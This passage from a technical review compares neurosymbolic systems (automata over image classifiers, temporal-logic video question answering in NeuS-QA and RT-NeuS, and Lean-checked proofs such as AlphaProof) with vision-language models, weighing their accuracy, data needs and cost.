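Someone therefore has to check what the formula means. Software by Bayat and colleagues translates each formula back into plain English by fixed rules and asks the user to confirm it. But in the experiment by Siu and colleagues described earlier, English translations did not help people judge what a temporal rule allowed. Checking the formula on test series with known verdicts seems safer.

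None of this favours a built-in rule over an outside tool. *NeSyA* would run a mistranslated formula exactly as written too, and training through that formula could also make the network learn false symbols, as in the earlier example of the rule that left out tiredness.

### Neurosymbolic automata against vision-language models

*Neurosymbolic Finite and Pushdown Automata* (Sasaki, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2025) provides the most direct comparison on sequences. In the first task, the system takes a series of images of handwritten letters and must decide whether the word they spell fits a pattern, such as "ends in k". In the second, the images show digits and operators, and the system must calculate the result from left to right.

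For each task, Sasaki and colleagues trained a small image classifier and connected it to a hand-written automaton. The second automaton also has a stack, a simple memory that holds the expression. They compared these systems with four open vision-language models of between 1.8 and 8 billion parameters, which received no training for the tasks.

| | Letter patterns | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's size | 423,000 parameters | 62,700 parameters |
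| Classifier's accuracy on single images | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Classifier with automaton | 82 of 100 correct | 88% with two numbers, 47% with ten |
| Best vision-language model | 44 of 100 correct | 0% |

Half of the letter series fit their pattern, so guessing would score about 50. The vision-language models often failed to produce a usable answer, and on the arithmetic task some wrote long, meaningless expressions without evaluating them. These small models were weak even for 2025 and are now far behind, so their scores don't show how well a current model would do. Sasaki and colleagues mention that a language model could write and run code for such problems, but they did not test this.

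The result is also weaker evidence for built-in rules than it looks. The classifiers learned from individually labelled images, about 179,000 of them for the letters, and the automaton was not used to train them. It ran afterwards on the classifiers' best guesses, as an outside tool would. The experiment therefore supports separating perception from rules, which advocates of outside tools also recommend, but it does not show that training through a rule reduces the amount of data needed.

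The small classifier does run much faster than the vision-language models. It took between 3 and 16 milliseconds per arithmetic expression, while they took between one second and about a minute.

### Temporal logic for long videos

In more recent work, pretrained models do both the translation and the perception. *NeuS-QA* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2025) answers multiple-choice questions about videos up to an hour long, such as what topping a woman adds after putting yogurt in a bowl. A vision-language model is normally given only a few dozen frames spread evenly across the video, so it can easily miss the relevant moment.

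*NeuS-QA* uses a language model to turn a question about a video into a list of events and a temporal formula. A vision-language model with 8 billion parameters then estimates the probability that each event occurs in each short window of frames. A model checker, which computes how likely a sequence is to satisfy a formula, finds a stretch of video that fits the formula. A second vision-language model receives 32 frames from that stretch and answers the question. None of these models is trained for the task.

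On questions about the order of events, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 50.4% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 49.6% to 58.3%. The percentages imply a test of 228 questions. For GPT-4o, 42 answers changed from wrong to right and 22 from right to wrong, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. On questions about film scenes, Qwen gained only three points.

Shah and colleagues also replaced the logic with a prompt asking a model whether each segment was relevant. Accuracy was 40.1%, lower than with frames from the whole video. The temporal formula evidently helped, although a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

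Liang, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *RT-NeuS* with other models and a larger set of 307 questions. Their own version skips frames that look irrelevant or repetitive and shows the final model only the parts of the stretch where the events occur.

| Model that answers | Frames from whole video | *NeuS-QA* | *RT-NeuS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 59.6% | 61.9% | 67.1% |
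| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 58.0% | 61.9% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.7% | 61.6% | 63.8% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 49.8% | 54.1% | 54.4% |

With InternVL2.5-8B, the best of these models on its own, *NeuS-QA* adds only two points, or seven questions. *RT-NeuS* does better mainly because it cuts the filler between events, which raised accuracy from 60.2% to 67.1% in a test of its separate parts. Much of the benefit therefore comes from using 32 frames well. Newer models have superseded all of these, and a model that can process far more frames would presumably need less of this help.

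The worked example in *RT-NeuS* also shows how easily a wrong formula can go unnoticed. The question is what a man uses some branches for after he has found them and stripped off the bark. The formula is "(eventually finds and eventually strips) until uses". The standard definition of "until" requires the part before it to hold at every step before he uses the branches. If he finds them at step 1, strips them at step 2 and uses them at step 3, "eventually finds" is already false at step 2, so the intended sequence doesn't satisfy the formula. A video that opens with him using the branches does. A correct version would be "eventually, he finds them and eventually strips them and eventually uses them", with each "eventually" nested inside the one before. The system may still select useful clips with the wrong formula, because it needs only roughly the right part of the video, but a safety check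 could not tolerate such an error.

Perception is the other weak point. Shah and colleagues note that if the model misses one event, the checker may treat the whole formula as unsatisfied and reject the right clip. The logic can certify at most that a clip fits the formula, given the reported events. It can't certify the final answer, which comes from a vision-language model.

### Pretrained symbols with a fixed rule

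One compromise is to use a pretrained model only to recognize the symbols and keep the fixed rule for the final answer. For the driving task, the vision-language model would give a probability for "tired", "blocked" and "fast" in each image, and the automaton would compute the answer from those probabilities. *NeuS-QA* already passes probabilities rather than best guesses to its checker, so this advantage of a probabilistic rule layer doesn't require training.

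The number of labeled training series then falls from 200 to zero. This is a larger reduction than any built-in rule has achieved on these tasks, although it depends on the enormous dataset used to pretrain the model. The symbols also start with roughly their ordinary meanings, which series labels alone can't supply.

The developer still needs labels for testing. Shah and colleagues used a separate validation set to adjust the model's probabilities, because an event given a probability of 0.8 may not be present 80% of the time. Small errors also add up over a long series. Suppose an alert driver goes fast on a clear road for 30 images, and the model wrongly reports a tired driver or a blocked road in 2% of them. If the errors are independent, the automaton will wrongly find a violation in 44% of such series.

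Labels for whole series could help correct this. A developer could feed the pretrained model's output into a rule layer and train the model further on these labels. All 728 shortcuts in the driver rule would still fit the labels, but training would start close to the correct reading and so should be less likely to end in a shortcut. This is plausible but unproven. The closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' digit experiment, where pretraining on 16 labelled digits was enough to make a failing system work.

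A developer can also have the large model label a set of images once and train a small network on those labels, though the small network may learn the large model's mistakes.

A small network takes less computation to run than a pretrained model. *NeuS-QA* calls its vision-language model about 1,200 times per video and takes nine minutes on average, up to 130 times as long as asking the model directly. *RT-NeuS* reduces this to 56 calls and 42 seconds, which is acceptable for an occasional question about a video. For a factory camera that runs all day, a small network with a rule layer could need much less computation, even if a pretrained model supplied its first labels.

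### Proof checkers

Formal mathematics is the strongest case for combining neural generation with symbolic checking. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step. If a step fails, the program rejects the proof, and the model can use the error message to try again.

Marra and colleagues name AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, as a prominent example. The 2026 *Nature* paper on it describes a network that learns by reinforcement learning to write proofs in Lean, whose checker determines which attempts succeed. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Together with a second system for geometry, it reached silver-medal level.

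In September 2026, Anthropic published a far larger result, the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to "Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026). The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* if *n* is a whole number greater than 2. To trust the result, a reader has to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement and its definitions match the theorem, but doesn't need to know how the agents found the proof.

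AlphaProof and Anthropic's agents both paired networks with an outside checker to produce certified output, which no sequence model in the earlier experiments offers. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because there are no images to misread, and because statements are short and proofs are long, so checking the translation of a statement takes little work compared with checking its proof. In the driving task, Lean could confirm that a verdict follows from the reported symbols, but not that the road was blocked.

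Neither result shows that symbolic rules reduce the need for data. AlphaProof trained on millions of formal problems. The checker made that practical by grading attempts without human labels, so it increased the supply of training data instead of reducing the amount needed. The networks are also as hard to interpret as any others. A person can inspect each line of the finished proof, but can't learn from it why the model chose those lines or how the model will behave on a task that has no checker.
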